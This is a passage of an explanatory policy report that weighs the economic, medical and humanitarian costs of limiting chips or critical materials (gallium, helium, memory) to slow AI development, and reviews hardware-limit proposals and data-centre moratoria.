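Here x lists the total output of each industry, Ax is the part that other industries use up, and y is the part that goes to final buyers such as households. If electronics companies need $20 of chips to make $100 of goods, losing those chips cuts electronics output by $100.

USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) applies such tables to a year in which China exports no gallium or germanium. The model starts with the market for the metal outside China:

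n = (P′/P)^εS − (P′/P)^εD

Here n is the share of supply that disappears after companies have drawn on their stocks, and P′/P is the new price divided by the old one. The elasticities εS and εD measure how strongly producers and buyers respond to the price. For gallium they are 0.40 and −0.53, so both respond weakly. The price rises slightly more than 2.5-fold and producers elsewhere make more, but buyers outside China still get 39.5% less gallium.

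The model then limits American industries to their share of what remains. It finds the pattern of output across 405 industries that is closest to the old one, and adds up the changes in their value added to get the change in GDP. For gallium, the loss is $3.1 billion, or about 0.013% of US GDP. Higher gallium prices account for 6% of that, and lower output for the rest. Nearly half of the loss falls on chipmakers.

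USGS's *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* (2025) extends the method to 84 mineral commodities and more than 1,200 scenarios. In each one, the United States loses its net imports from one country for a year and can't get them through third countries.

| Study | What stops for a year | Loss of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | All Chinese gallium exports | $3.1 billion (range 1.7–8.2) |
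| 2024 | All Chinese germanium exports | $0.4 billion (range 0.01–1.1) |
| 2024 | Both | $3.4 billion (range 1.7–9.0) |
| 2025 | US gallium imports from China | $1.4 billion |
| 2025 | US germanium imports from China | $0.8 billion |
| 2025 | US tungsten imports from China | $0.5 billion |
| 2025 | US yttrium imports from China | $0.3 billion |
| 2025 | US samarium imports from China | $4.5 billion |
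| 2025 | US rhodium imports from South Africa | $64 billion |

Limiting rhodium would cost the most. Carmakers, which use it in catalytic converters, would bear most of the loss, and chipmakers would bear little of it. According to the 2025 study, limiting helium would have almost no effect on US GDP, because American producers would gain about as much from higher prices as American users would lose. A country without its own helium would fare worse.

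These models could be wrong in either direction. They assume downstream customers can't switch products, for example from optical fibre to wireless links, which makes losses look larger. They also leave out imports that fail to arrive because a foreign factory lacks the metal, which makes losses look smaller. The yttrium result seems low. In the model, the whole country loses only $0.3 billion in a year, while the rare-earth shortage of 2026 cost one American manufacturer hundreds of millions of dollars a month, though that is revenue rather than GDP.

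The estimates cover a short disruption, but Nedal Nassar, lead author of the 2024 study, points out in Metal Tech News (2024) that new sources and substitutes often take far longer to develop.

### Where the $600 billion gallium figure comes from

Many reports give a far larger number. Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs write in *De-risking Gallium Supply Chains* (2023) that a 30% disruption of gallium supply could reduce US economic output by $602 billion, or 2.1% of GDP. FP Analytics' *Artificial Intelligence and the Critical Minerals Crunch* (2025) repeats the figure and attributes it to USGS, although USGS had published its own much lower estimate about a year earlier.

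Funaiole and colleagues credit the number to Manley, Alonso and Nassar (2022), in *A model to assess industry vulnerability to disruptions in mineral commodity supplies*. Nassar also led the 2024 study, which lists several weaknesses of the earlier model:

- It used data from 2012.
- It treated everything an industry makes as if it contained the missing mineral.
- It ignored the mineral's price and the absolute amount that industries use.
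- Its results depended heavily on a largely arbitrary choice of how far demand for each industry's products could fall.

The second weakness matters most for gallium. Suppose a chip industry sells $100 billion of products a year and a tenth of them contain gallium. If gallium supply falls by 30%, the old method gives a loss of $30 billion, because it also counts silicon chips that need no gallium. Treating the gallium products separately lowers the estimated loss to $3 billion. The error grows when the estimate also includes lost output of computers, cars and other products that contain chips.

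The percentage also looks mislabelled, because the $602 billion is probably a loss of gross output rather than GDP. If $602 billion is 2.1% of a total, the total is about $28.7 trillion. US GDP was about $16 trillion in 2012 and $26 trillion in 2022, but the gross output of American industries was close to $29 trillion in 2012. Gross output is much larger than GDP because it counts a chip once when the chipmaker sells it and again as part of the finished computer.

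The figure is not a reliable estimate of lost GDP. In the 2024 model, buyers lose 39.5% of their gallium, more than the 30% in the older scenario, yet the estimated loss is about 200 times smaller. Even the 2024 model's highest estimate is about 70 times smaller. Using the old model, Manley and colleagues also found large economic declines from disruptions of mica, lithium and fluorspar, but the leading scenarios for these minerals in the 2025 study cost between $2 million and $82 million.

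### What chip shortages cost

A broad cut becomes expensive once it stops the production of ordinary chips. *Examining industry vulnerability* (Manley, Alonso and Nassar, 2022) found that a shortage of semiconductor materials such as gallium could spread from electronics to carmaking. A shortage of chips spread to carmaking in 2021. Carmakers had cancelled chip orders at the start of the pandemic, and when demand recovered, fabs had already promised their capacity to other customers.

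The consultancy AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that the chip shortage would cut that year's car production by 7.7 million vehicles and cost carmakers $210 billion in revenue. That is about $27,000 for each unbuilt vehicle, most of which needed only a few hundred dollars' worth of chips. S&P Global Mobility later put the lost production at more than 9.5 million vehicles in 2021 and another 3 million in 2022.

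The lost revenue overstates the damage to the economy, because buyers spent some of the money on other things or bought a car later. Carmakers adapted by leaving out some electronic features, keeping the scarce chips for their most profitable models and raising prices, so much of the cost fell on car buyers. General Motors earned a record adjusted operating profit of $14.3 billion in 2021.

The largest estimates are for a conflict over Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics put the cost of a blockade at $5 trillion and of a war at $10 trillion, according to MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024). Bloomberg's newer estimate for a war between the United States and China is $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world GDP, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Taiwan's economy would shrink by 40%, South Korea's by 23%, China's by 11% and America's by 6.6%, according to The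 Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*.

A confidential 2022 study for the US chip industry found that losing Taiwan's chips alone would cut American output by 11%, according to a New York Times investigation in The Spokesman-Review. That is more than Bloomberg's estimate of the US loss from a whole war, which is odd because a war would do much more than stop chip deliveries. The two estimates probably rest on different assumptions about how easily companies could replace the chips or manage without them.

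Bloomberg's 2024 estimate allowed for very little adaptation by companies. It assumed that production would fall in line with the supply of chips, so output of smartphones and other advanced electronics would drop by 60% in a blockade and 85% in a war, according to The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*. Carmakers' experience in 2021 suggests that companies would find some ways to cope, so the Taiwan figures are best read as an upper limit for a broad cut that stops most advanced chips.

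### What the AI build-out adds to the economy

An AI-only limit would spare carmakers and phone makers, but it would reduce one of the largest investment programmes in the world. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. That category includes much besides AI. Its net contribution was also considerably smaller, because the United States imports many of the chips and servers, and statisticians subtract imports from GDP.

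In February 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $650 billion that year, up from roughly $410 billion in 2025. The increase equals about 0.8% of US GDP, and would add about 0.3 percentage points to US growth if 60% of it is spent on imports and foreign sites. An AI-only limit that cut the planned total by 30% would leave it at $455 billion, still more than in 2025. If the same share is spent on imports and foreign sites, US output would be about $80 billion, or 0.25%, lower than under the original plans.

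Taiwan is much more exposed. Its economy grew by nearly 9% in 2025 with the help of AI chips, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026). TSMC's revenue and margin for the third quarter of 2026 imply a gross profit of about $31 billion. At that rate, a year's gross profit would equal roughly an eighth of Taiwan's GDP. TSMC could sell some of the freed wafers to phone makers, but demand there is weak. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that expensive components were putting pressure on consumer markets, according to Exame (2026).

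South Korea's economy depends on memory chips, and semiconductors made up about a quarter of its exports in 2025. An HBM limit would directly hurt SK Hynix and Samsung, though both could switch production lines to ordinary memory, which is also scarce.

Higher prices would protect chipmakers from part of the loss. If sales of AI chips fall by 1.5% for every 1% rise in price, a limit that cuts shipments by 30% would raise the price by about 27% and reduce revenue by only 11%. AI companies would bear most of the loss through higher prices and fewer chips. A government could turn part of that loss into public revenue by auctioning the right to buy chips.

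Share prices could fall further than output. TSMC's 20 largest customers alone were worth about $7.4 trillion in early 2024, according to The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, and AI companies' values have risen greatly since. Economists often estimate that households spend about 3 cents less a year for each dollar they lose in shares. If a limit reduced the value of shares by $5 trillion, spending would fall by about $150 billion a year, nearly twice the direct loss of US output. But investors might react less strongly, since scarcity makes existing chips more valuable.

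Limits would likewise hurt some lenders and help others. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that data centres would cost about $2.9 trillion by 2028, and that the largest technology companies could cover only about half of that from their own cash flow. Lenders to a half-built data centre would lose money if no chips arrived and the building earned no rent. But if a loan were secured by working AI chips, the lender would be safer, because the borrower could rent the chips out for more.

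### The productivity that a delay gives up

AI also makes other industries more productive, and a delay postpones some of those gains. Suppose AI raises yearly world output by a further fraction g of GDP each year until its contribution levels off after T years. A one-month delay then lowers output by one twelfth of g in each of those years:

productivity cost per month of delay = g × world GDP × T ÷ 12

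World GDP is about $110 trillion. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that AI could raise it by 7% over ten years, so g is 0.7% and a month of delay costs about $640 billion. MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise US productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Applied to the whole world, his figure gives about $60 billion for each month of delay.

Acemoglu's estimate is probably too low now, because he based it on what AI could do before agents could handle tasks that take people hours. Even Goldman's could be too low if AI speeds up science. But a chip limit wouldn't take away the models companies already have, and many companies are still learning to use them. A month's delay at the frontier might therefore postpone the economic gains by less than a month.

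### Cost per month of delay

The two policies are easiest to compare by what each month of delay costs:

cost per month of delay = total cost ÷ months gained

Suppose either policy cuts a year's AI chip shipments by 30%, which causes a delay of about 2.7 months in the earlier example. For the AI-only limit, suppose also that the world planned to build 25 gigawatts of AI data centres that year at $30 billion per gigawatt, or $750 billion in total. A 30% cut would remove $225 billion of output if the workers and factories affected sat idle.

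Industries that use chips directly produce nearly $6 trillion of value added a year, according to a Bloomberg figure in The Day. If the broad cut causes a material shortage that reduces the supply of all chips by 30%, and these industries shrink in proportion, they would lose about $1.8 trillion a year.

Under a broad cut, suppliers might instead serve the highest bidders first. If those were AI chipmakers, and AI chips used 5% of a gas, as in the earlier example, the supply would have to fall by 96.5% to reduce AI chip production by 30%, leaving no gas for other chips.

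| | AI-only limit | Broad cut, everyone loses 30% | Broad cut, highest bidders served first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost output | $225 billion | $1.8 trillion | Up to $6 trillion |
| Months gained | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Lost output per month of delay | $83 billion | $670 billion | Up to $2.2 trillion |
| Productivity given up per month | $60–640 billion | $60–640 billion | $60–640 billion |

The broad cut would cost more than the table shows because hospitals, laboratories and other users would also lose the material. Its cost would fall to that of the AI-only limit only if chip users could find ways around seven-eighths of their shortage. If half the workers and factories freed by the AI-only limit were put to other work, the output lost under that limit would fall to about $42 billion a month.

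The length of the delay matters just as much. If leading developers protected themselves so well that the frontier was delayed by only one month, the AI-only limit would cost $225 billion in lost output for that month of delay. A cut in gallium supply could cost the United States $3.1 billion but might barely delay AI, because AI processors are silicon chips. The cost per month of delay would then be extremely high.

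Forgone productivity has a large effect on whether either policy is worthwhile. With Goldman's forecast, it makes up almost 90% of the cost of the AI-only limit. It doesn't affect the choice between the policies, since both cause the same delay.

### Is the delay worth the price?

The case for accepting these costs depends on how large the losses from a catastrophe would be. Suppose advanced AI could cause a disaster that cost ten years of world output, or $1,100 trillion, not counting deaths. The AI-only limit costs between $143 billion and $723 billion a month in the table. To break even, each month of delay would have to lower the chance of the disaster by between 0.013 and 0.066 percentage points. For the broad cut in which everyone loses 30%, the reduction would have to be between 0.066 and 0.12 percentage points.

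The Stanford economist Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with a different method. He noted that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and that many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI would be justified, even if people cared only about those alive today. By comparison, the AI-only limit costs between 0.4% and 1.8% of one year's world GDP over the full 2.7 months.

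Jones's result depends on the spending being effective, and the case for a hardware limit is weakest on that point. Nobody has measured how much a month of delay reduces the risk, and the reduction could be close to zero. Developers might spend the time on the same work as before, and safety researchers also need chips. A delay of less than three months leaves little time to invent a new safety method, test it and persuade every leading company to use it. The delay could also shrink if chip production caught up after the limit ended.

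Amodei's proposed waiting period for new models might achieve a similar delay at a lower economic cost. The economy would still lose productivity, but no fab or data centre would have to stand idle. A government choosing an AI-only limit would need a reason to think it could enforce a limit on chips more reliably than a rule on how companies use their models.

A longer limit would give researchers more time, but each month of delay would cost more. If shipments stayed at their first-year level for three years, compute would fall about 13 months behind. If the cost of a unit of compute also fell by 30% a year, companies would invest about $2.3 trillion less than planned over the three years. That is around $170 billion for each month of delay, twice as much as under the one-year cut. Much of that money would not be lost, because with three years' notice investors could put it into other industries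 before anyone had built the extra fabs and data centres.

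## Who would go without care, phones or income?

Some of the most serious losses from a shortage barely show up in GDP. The helium shortage of 2026, for example, has hit research laboratories harder than hospitals. Joe Sachleben's laboratory at the University of Chicago uses nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) machines, which reveal the structure of molecules, to help develop treatments for breast cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Every couple of months it has to pour about 100 litres of liquid helium onto the machines' superconducting magnets, because a magnet that gets too warm can break. CBS News reported in October that his supplier had offered him only half of what he had used the year before, so he had to decide which machines to sacrifice. He found a backup supplier, but it soon warned him that it was running out too.

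Other laboratories had similar trouble as early as April, according to Physics Today. The Martinos Center for Biomedical Imaging in Boston could get no liquid helium from its supplier and expected to shut down a magnet for scanning rodents if that continued. A University of Connecticut laboratory needed 2,000 litres to start up a second-hand NMR machine and had to agree to pay double the price. In Japan, laboratories that couldn't recapture their helium were shutting down instruments, and researchers crowded into shared centres that could recapture it. Research uses about 10% of the world's helium. Nobody has published a count of the experiments lost to the shortage.

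### Why MRI scanners kept running

MRI scanners also need liquid helium for their superconducting magnets. In April, the health authority in Saskatchewan, Canada, said its supplier would temporarily cut its helium by 50%, but it reported no effect on patients. HealthPro Canada, which buys supplies for about 80% of the country's hospitals and health authorities, had seen no effect on patients either, according to Global News' *Why the Iran war has renewed calls for a sovereign medical supply*.

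A working MRI scanner needs little helium, roughly 100 litres a year. A typical one uses somewhat more than 1,000 litres over a lifetime of at least ten years, according to Fierce Biotech's *MRI providers keep eye on rising helium prices amid war in Iran*. Two NMR machines at a Toronto cancer research centre need much more, about 500 litres between them every five weeks, or 2,600 litres a year each.

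If the price of helium rose by $60 a litre, to roughly three times what some American laboratories paid in the spring, the scanner would cost $6,000 more a year to run. At 3,000 scans a year, that is $2 a scan. The two machines in Toronto would cost an extra $312,000.

Some of the warnings about hospitals therefore look overstated. *War in Iran Threatens Helium Supplies for the World's MRI Machines* (Anderson, 2026) argues that hospitals can't outbid chipmakers because they have thin margins and regulated prices. But helium is a tiny part of the cost of a scan, as it is of a chip, so most hospitals could pay much more for it. They are in greater danger if no supplier has any to sell. The helium consultant Phil Kornbluth told the British Medical Journal that Britain produces no helium and has no store that would last for months, according to Healthcare Digital's *How are Helium Shortages Impacting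 Healthcare Supply Chains?*.

New MRI scanners are more vulnerable to a helium shortage than old ones, because each takes 1,500 to 2,000 litres of helium to fill. Harsh Mahajan, who runs a chain of imaging centres in India, expected the shortage to delay installations and make them more expensive, according to ETV Bharat's *Helium Shortage Threatens MRI Services In India Amid Global Supply Disruptions* (2026). If helium cost $60 more a litre, filling a scanner would cost at least $90,000 extra. A rich country with plenty of scanners could put off buying more, but patients in a country with very few would keep waiting for their first scan.

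The evidence from poorer countries is mostly forecasts like Mahajan's. Arab Finance's *A Silent Challenge* warns that Egypt's hospitals are at risk because the country has no helium of its own and little foreign currency to buy it. Neither article reports a cancelled scan, but hospitals in poorer countries may have had problems that never reached the press, so the Canadian experience is a poor guide to theirs.

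The war has hurt health care in ways unrelated to helium. It delayed shipments of drug ingredients from India, and higher fuel prices and disrupted flights made it harder to move medicines that have to stay cold. Limiting helium to slow AI would cause none of these problems. However, it could cause a worse helium shortage, because the government would have to stop American producers from replacing the lost gas as they did for many buyers in 2026.

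### What protected patients?

Helium suppliers favoured hospitals from the start. In March they were sending their remaining gas to medical imaging, chipmaking, aerospace and nuclear energy, according to ChemAnalyst's *Helium Supplies Tighten, Forcing Prioritization Toward Critical Industries*.

It's hard to tell how much this priority helped. Saskatchewan lost half its supply despite it, and its scanners may have kept running because they rarely need a refill. In earlier shortages, some imaging providers ran short because chipmakers outbid them. A good test would compare hospitals that had priority with similar ones that didn't.

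Priority for hospitals also leaves out some medical work, as would a rule that protected only MRI scanners. Sachleben's laboratory helps develop cancer drugs, but suppliers treat it as a research customer. Olaris, a diagnostics company, uses NMR to check kidney transplant patients' urine for signs that the new organ is failing.

Contracts gave large buyers some protection. HealthPro refused its suppliers' price increases and held them to their contracts. It also began identifying the older scanners, which use helium fastest, so it could help those first if the shortage got worse. Small independent clinics lack such an organisation, and Indian experts expected them to run short before large hospitals.

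Recycling helium is the best-documented safeguard for laboratories. After earlier shortages, many universities bought equipment that captures evaporating helium and turns it back into liquid. Stuart Brown, chair of physics and astronomy at UCLA, told Physics Today that UCLA now buys a small fraction of the helium it would have bought five or ten years ago. But the equipment is expensive and takes up space, and its vibrations can spoil some high-precision measurements. In the 2022 shortage, some laboratories without it had to close temporarily and others paid 30% more, according to RSNA's *Keeping An Eye on the Potential Shortage of Helium for MRIs*.

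Hospitals can buy scanners with sealed magnets, which need only a little helium in the factory and no refills. The Indian emergency physician Tamorish Kole told ETV Bharat that these have weaker magnets and can't fully replace conventional scanners, but the gap is narrowing. Siemens Healthineers won US approval in 2025 for one with a 1.5-tesla magnet, a standard strength in hospitals. Replacing the world's older machines will still take many years.

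Hospitals can't guard against a shortage by stockpiling liquid helium, because it boils away within about 45 days even in the best shipping containers. Governments can store the gas underground for much longer. The United States did so until 2024, when it sold its reserve to the gas company Messer despite objections from critics who feared for the country's supply, according to AuntMinnie's *BBC report warns of coming helium shortages*.

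### How AI's demand for memory reached phone buyers

Phone buyers are already paying more because of the growth of AI. Multiyear supply agreements and AI orders now tie up about half of the world's memory capacity, according to forecasts by the market research firm IDC described in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). Phone and computer makers have to compete for the rest. The war with Iran has also raised their oil and transport costs, but the memory shortage is still the main cause of higher prices, according to TelcoNews.

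The table gives IDC's December forecasts, as reported by Gangwar and in Mediasat's *IDC* (2026). The 2025 figures for phone prices and PC shipments are calculated from IDC's percentage changes.

| | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average smartphone price | About $455 | $586 (+29%) | $682 (+16.5%) |
| Smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
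| Smartphones under $200 | 533 million | No figure | About 180 million |
| PCs shipped | About 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

IDC expects average PC prices to be almost 35% higher in the last quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and to rise by another 16% in 2027.

The rise in the average phone price overstates how much more people pay for the same phone. If a shop sells equal numbers of $100 and $500 phones, its average price is $300. If it drops the cheaper model, the average rises to $500, though neither phone's price has changed. Counterpoint Research, another market research firm, found that existing models cost about 15% more in 2026, while new ones cost about 25% more than comparable models from the year before. Overall, phone prices rose 21% in India but only 5% in the United States, according to Digital Trends' *AI's massive appetite could make cheap smartphones much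 harder to find*.

The disappearance of cheap phones matters more to poor buyers than the average price does, and it has already begun. Companies shipped 173 million phones priced below $100 in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, shipments of these phones were almost 60% lower than a year earlier, according to IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026).

The 2027 figures are much less certain. IDC has cut its forecast for phones under $200 that year by 105 million, from 285 million. Counterpoint expects total phone shipments to fall by 6% in 2027, about half the drop IDC forecasts, according to Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026).

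Cheap phones are disappearing first because memory is so much of their cost. In early 2026 it made up more than 64% of the cost of parts in phones priced below $99, according to the research firm Omdia, cited in ITWeb's *Sub-$400 smartphone shipments to take a knock*. If memory prices rise by another 50%, the parts for such a phone will cost about a third more, and its maker has little profit to give up and few features left to remove. Memory is a smaller share of the cost of an expensive phone, and the buyer can often pay in instalments. IDC therefore expects shipments in 2027 to fall by 20% in the Middle East and Africa but by only 3% in the United States.

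### What a cheap phone provides

For people without a computer or a nearby bank branch, a phone may be the only way to save money safely, receive wages or send cash to relatives. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that M-Pesa, a Kenyan service for sending money by phone, had lifted 194,000 households out of poverty, or about 2% of the country's households. South Africa's MomConnect service sends health advice to the phones of pregnant women and new mothers and lets them ask questions.

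M-Pesa works on basic phones, and MomConnect can send ordinary text messages, so people who can't afford a smartphone keep some of these benefits. But they lose access to most websites, online job applications, video calls with a doctor and AI chatbots.

Even before the latest price rises, many people couldn't afford to go online. The GSMA, which represents mobile network operators, found that an entry-level smartphone costs the poorest fifth of people about 44% of their monthly income, and 76% in sub-Saharan Africa. A 15% price rise would increase these shares to 51% and 87%. According to ITWeb's *AI boom threatens smartphone affordability* (2026), 3.4 billion people live within reach of mobile broadband but don't use it, and the GSMA considers handset prices the biggest barrier. Some families share a phone or keep an old one for longer, so a drop in sales doesn't take an equal number of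 people offline.

A limit on high-bandwidth memory alone could free production lines for phone memory, but a limit on all memory would hurt phone buyers more than AI companies. If a government cut total memory output by 10% and the contracts that reserve half of production were still filled in full, buyers without those contracts would lose 20% of their supply.

IDC doubts that lower AI spending would quickly help phone buyers. Some memory contracts with cloud companies run until 2030 or 2031, according to Libero's *Smartphone sempre più cari*. A legal limit could work faster than a voluntary slowdown because it could stop memory makers from delivering the memory they had promised. The makers would still need time to convert their production lines.

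Governments can also protect buyers by cutting taxes on cheap phones. In April 2025, South Africa abolished a 9% luxury tax on phones priced below 2,500 rand, or roughly $150. The GSMA says this reversed a long decline in sales of entry-level phones and added about 100,000 smartphone sales a month. But that figure appears to be the 1.1 million phones sold divided by 11 months, which would attribute every sale to the tax cut. Removing a 9% tax can lower the price by at most about 8%, so it wouldn't fully offset a 15% price increase.

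### When electronics companies avoided Congo's minerals

Limits on materials can also take income from the people who mine them. The best-studied case is section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform law passed in July 2010. The section covers gold and the electronics metals tin, tungsten and tantalum. Congress wanted to cut off the money that armed groups in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo were taking from miners. The law required companies listed on US stock markets to investigate where their minerals came from and report whether armed groups might have profited, but it didn't ban anyone from buying them.

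Many companies decided it was easier to avoid the region. Congo supplied only about 15% of the world's tantalum and very little of its tin or tungsten, so they could buy elsewhere. Congo's government banned mining by hand in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. In April 2011, an industry group that included Apple and HP stopped buying from smelters that couldn't prove their minerals hadn't funded the conflict. A Malaysian smelter that had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin then left the market. Before the law, about 785,000 people in eastern Congo had worked as miners, mostly with simple tools.

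Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights*, studied what happened to infants. They used a 2013 survey that asked mothers whether and when their children had died. The villages of interest were inside the zone that companies avoided and within 20 kilometres of a tin, tungsten or tantalum mine. The study compared them with two other groups:

- villages near the same kinds of mine outside the zone, which shows the effect of world mineral prices
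- villages inside the zone but farther from a mine, which shows the effect of regional events such as fighting.

Before the law, infant deaths followed similar trends in all three groups. By the study's conservative estimate, the law raised deaths in the first year of life near the affected mines from 60 to 146 per 1,000 births, an increase of 143%.

Several other findings suggest that lost mining income was responsible. Deaths rose near tin, tungsten and tantalum mines that no armed group had controlled, but not near gold mines, where the boycott was ineffective because gold is easy to smuggle. Mothers in the affected villages also had fewer bed nets, which protect against malaria.

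Part of the 143% may be an improvement that the affected villages missed, because infant deaths near mines outside the zone fell as mineral prices rose. The effects of the American law are also hard to separate from those of the Congolese ban. Parker and colleagues think the ban was probably a response to the law, but some scholars argue that Congo's government wanted to clear informal miners off land it had promised to industrial companies.

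The law doesn't seem to have reduced violence either. *More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) compared 70 territories in eastern Congo from 2004 to 2015, using the locations of 2,282 mining sites. In territories with an average number of gold mines, battles became 44% more common than before the law, looting 51% and violence against civilians 28%. An earlier study's explanation was that armed groups that had lived off tin miners lost that income, so some robbed civilians and others fought for control of gold mines.

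Later research has mostly strengthened this conclusion. *Good Intentions Gone Bad?* looked at Congo and all the surrounding countries, which the law also covers, and found no evidence that conflict had fallen across the region. It suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated the harm inside Congo, because if violence spreads from affected areas into comparison areas, the difference between them understates the true effect.

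Supporters of the law cite a 2014 report that found armed groups and the Congolese army had left 67% of the tin, tungsten and tantalum mines surveyed. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that violence fell, because armed groups that left a mine could attack people elsewhere.

Congo's experience is most relevant to a limit that suddenly excludes one region's materials. A limit that applied only to AI would affect miners much less. AI data centres use roughly 3–4% of the world's copper, so building 30% fewer would reduce copper demand by about 1%, spread across mines in many countries.

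### What slower AI would spare people

Lower demand for minerals could also reduce some of the harm mining does. Armed groups or soldiers were regularly present at about half of eastern Congo's small mines, where they collected illegal taxes and sometimes forced people to work. During the 1998–2003 war, militias used forced labour in an estimated 98% of the country's mining, according to *Reducing maternal mortality in sub–Saharan Africa*. Mines can also pollute nearby villages' drinking water.

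But an AI-only limit would do little to end these abuses, for the same reason that it would take little income from miners. Congo's armed groups survived even the much larger fall in demand after 2010, some by turning to trade in charcoal, cannabis and palm oil. Parker and colleagues also considered whether less mining might improve children's health by reducing pollution and fighting, but any such benefit was far smaller than the harm.

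People who live near planned data centres would gain more, because they would face less competition for water and less pressure on electricity bills. But some towns would lose construction jobs and tax revenue.

### Medical benefits that would arrive later

AI already helps doctors. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which involved more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read mammograms found 29% more breast cancers and had 44% less reading to do. A limit on new chips wouldn't take this kind of tool away, but it could delay better tools and new drugs. A rough calculation shows how much that might matter:

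extra deaths = deaths that AI would prevent each year × length of the delay in years

About 60 million people die each year. If future AI prevented 1% of those deaths, it would save 600,000 lives a year. If a 30% cut in one year's chip shipments delayed this benefit by 2.7 months, about 135,000 more people would die. The 1% is an illustration, since nobody knows how many deaths AI will prevent.

The medical delay could be shorter than the delay to frontier models. A new drug needs years of clinical trials, and hospitals take time to adopt new tools, so extra chips often wouldn't get a treatment to patients sooner. A broad cut in helium would slow medicine more directly. Laboratories like Sachleben's would have to shut down machines that researchers need to develop and test drugs, including drugs that AI helped design.

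## Could governments agree on a limit that falls on AI and holds across borders?

Governments could design a limit that falls mainly on AI, for example by capping production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but they are not close to agreeing on one. A cap would need the United States, South Korea and probably China to take part. US-Chinese talks in late 2026 covered AI accidents and testing but not chip supply. Most proposals for limiting hardware target chips, fabs or data centres and barely mention raw materials.

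### Proposals to limit hardware

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, made the most sweeping proposal in April 2026. He called on governments to dismantle the supply chain for AI compute by getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. They would do this under an international agreement that let them check on one another. Governments would buy out the companies involved and pay people, perhaps well above the market price, to hand in chips missing from official counts.

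Krueger sees this as a way to avoid mass surveillance. If dangerous AI keeps getting cheaper to build, he argues, governments will gradually start monitoring what everyone does with computers. With few AI chips left, they would have less to monitor, though they might have to watch people who had worked in the industry. He also thinks consumers would lose little besides AI, because phones and laptops haven't improved much in a decade. That seems too optimistic, because TSMC's advanced fabs also make phone and computer processors, and older fabs probably couldn't make replacements for all of them.

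The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from AI, would let existing chips keep running. Its draft treaty comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to postpone AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. The draft sorts training runs by the total number of calculations:

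- Developers could do runs below 10²² calculations freely.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.
- The treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴.

Developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ calculations by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary*, so the ban would end frontier training.

To enforce this, countries would have to move any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An international body would also monitor the factories that make AI chips, and governments would have to close any factory it couldn't monitor. Sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines would need the body's approval. MIRI's plans mention raw materials mainly as a penalty, since countries outside the treaty could lose access to them.

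If an H100 does about 500 trillion useful calculations a second during training, 16 of them would pass the monitoring threshold in two weeks but would need four years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ calculations. Better algorithms would shorten the time needed to get the same result. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute required falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years, 16 chips could match the result of a 10²⁴-calculation run in about eight weeks. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and faster AI chips.

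A US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would ban the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes a law to make AI safe, share its gains with workers, and protect electricity prices and the environment (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). It would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards. Without the export ban, companies could install the same chips abroad.

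The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would ban the "construction or upgrading" of AI data centre projects, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. If "upgrading" doesn't include replacing old chips in existing buildings, owners could still add compute that way.

The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. In March, AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber. The House version had nine cosponsors when Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, but President Trump could veto the bill.

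### What local moratoria have done

States and towns have gone further than Congress. On 14 July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a pause of up to a year on new permits for data centres that use 50 megawatts or more, according to *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (Reuters, 2026). The legislature had passed a bill with a 20-megawatt threshold in June. It was on its way to Hochul in early December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026). Maine's governor vetoed a similar pause in April. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to stop construction.

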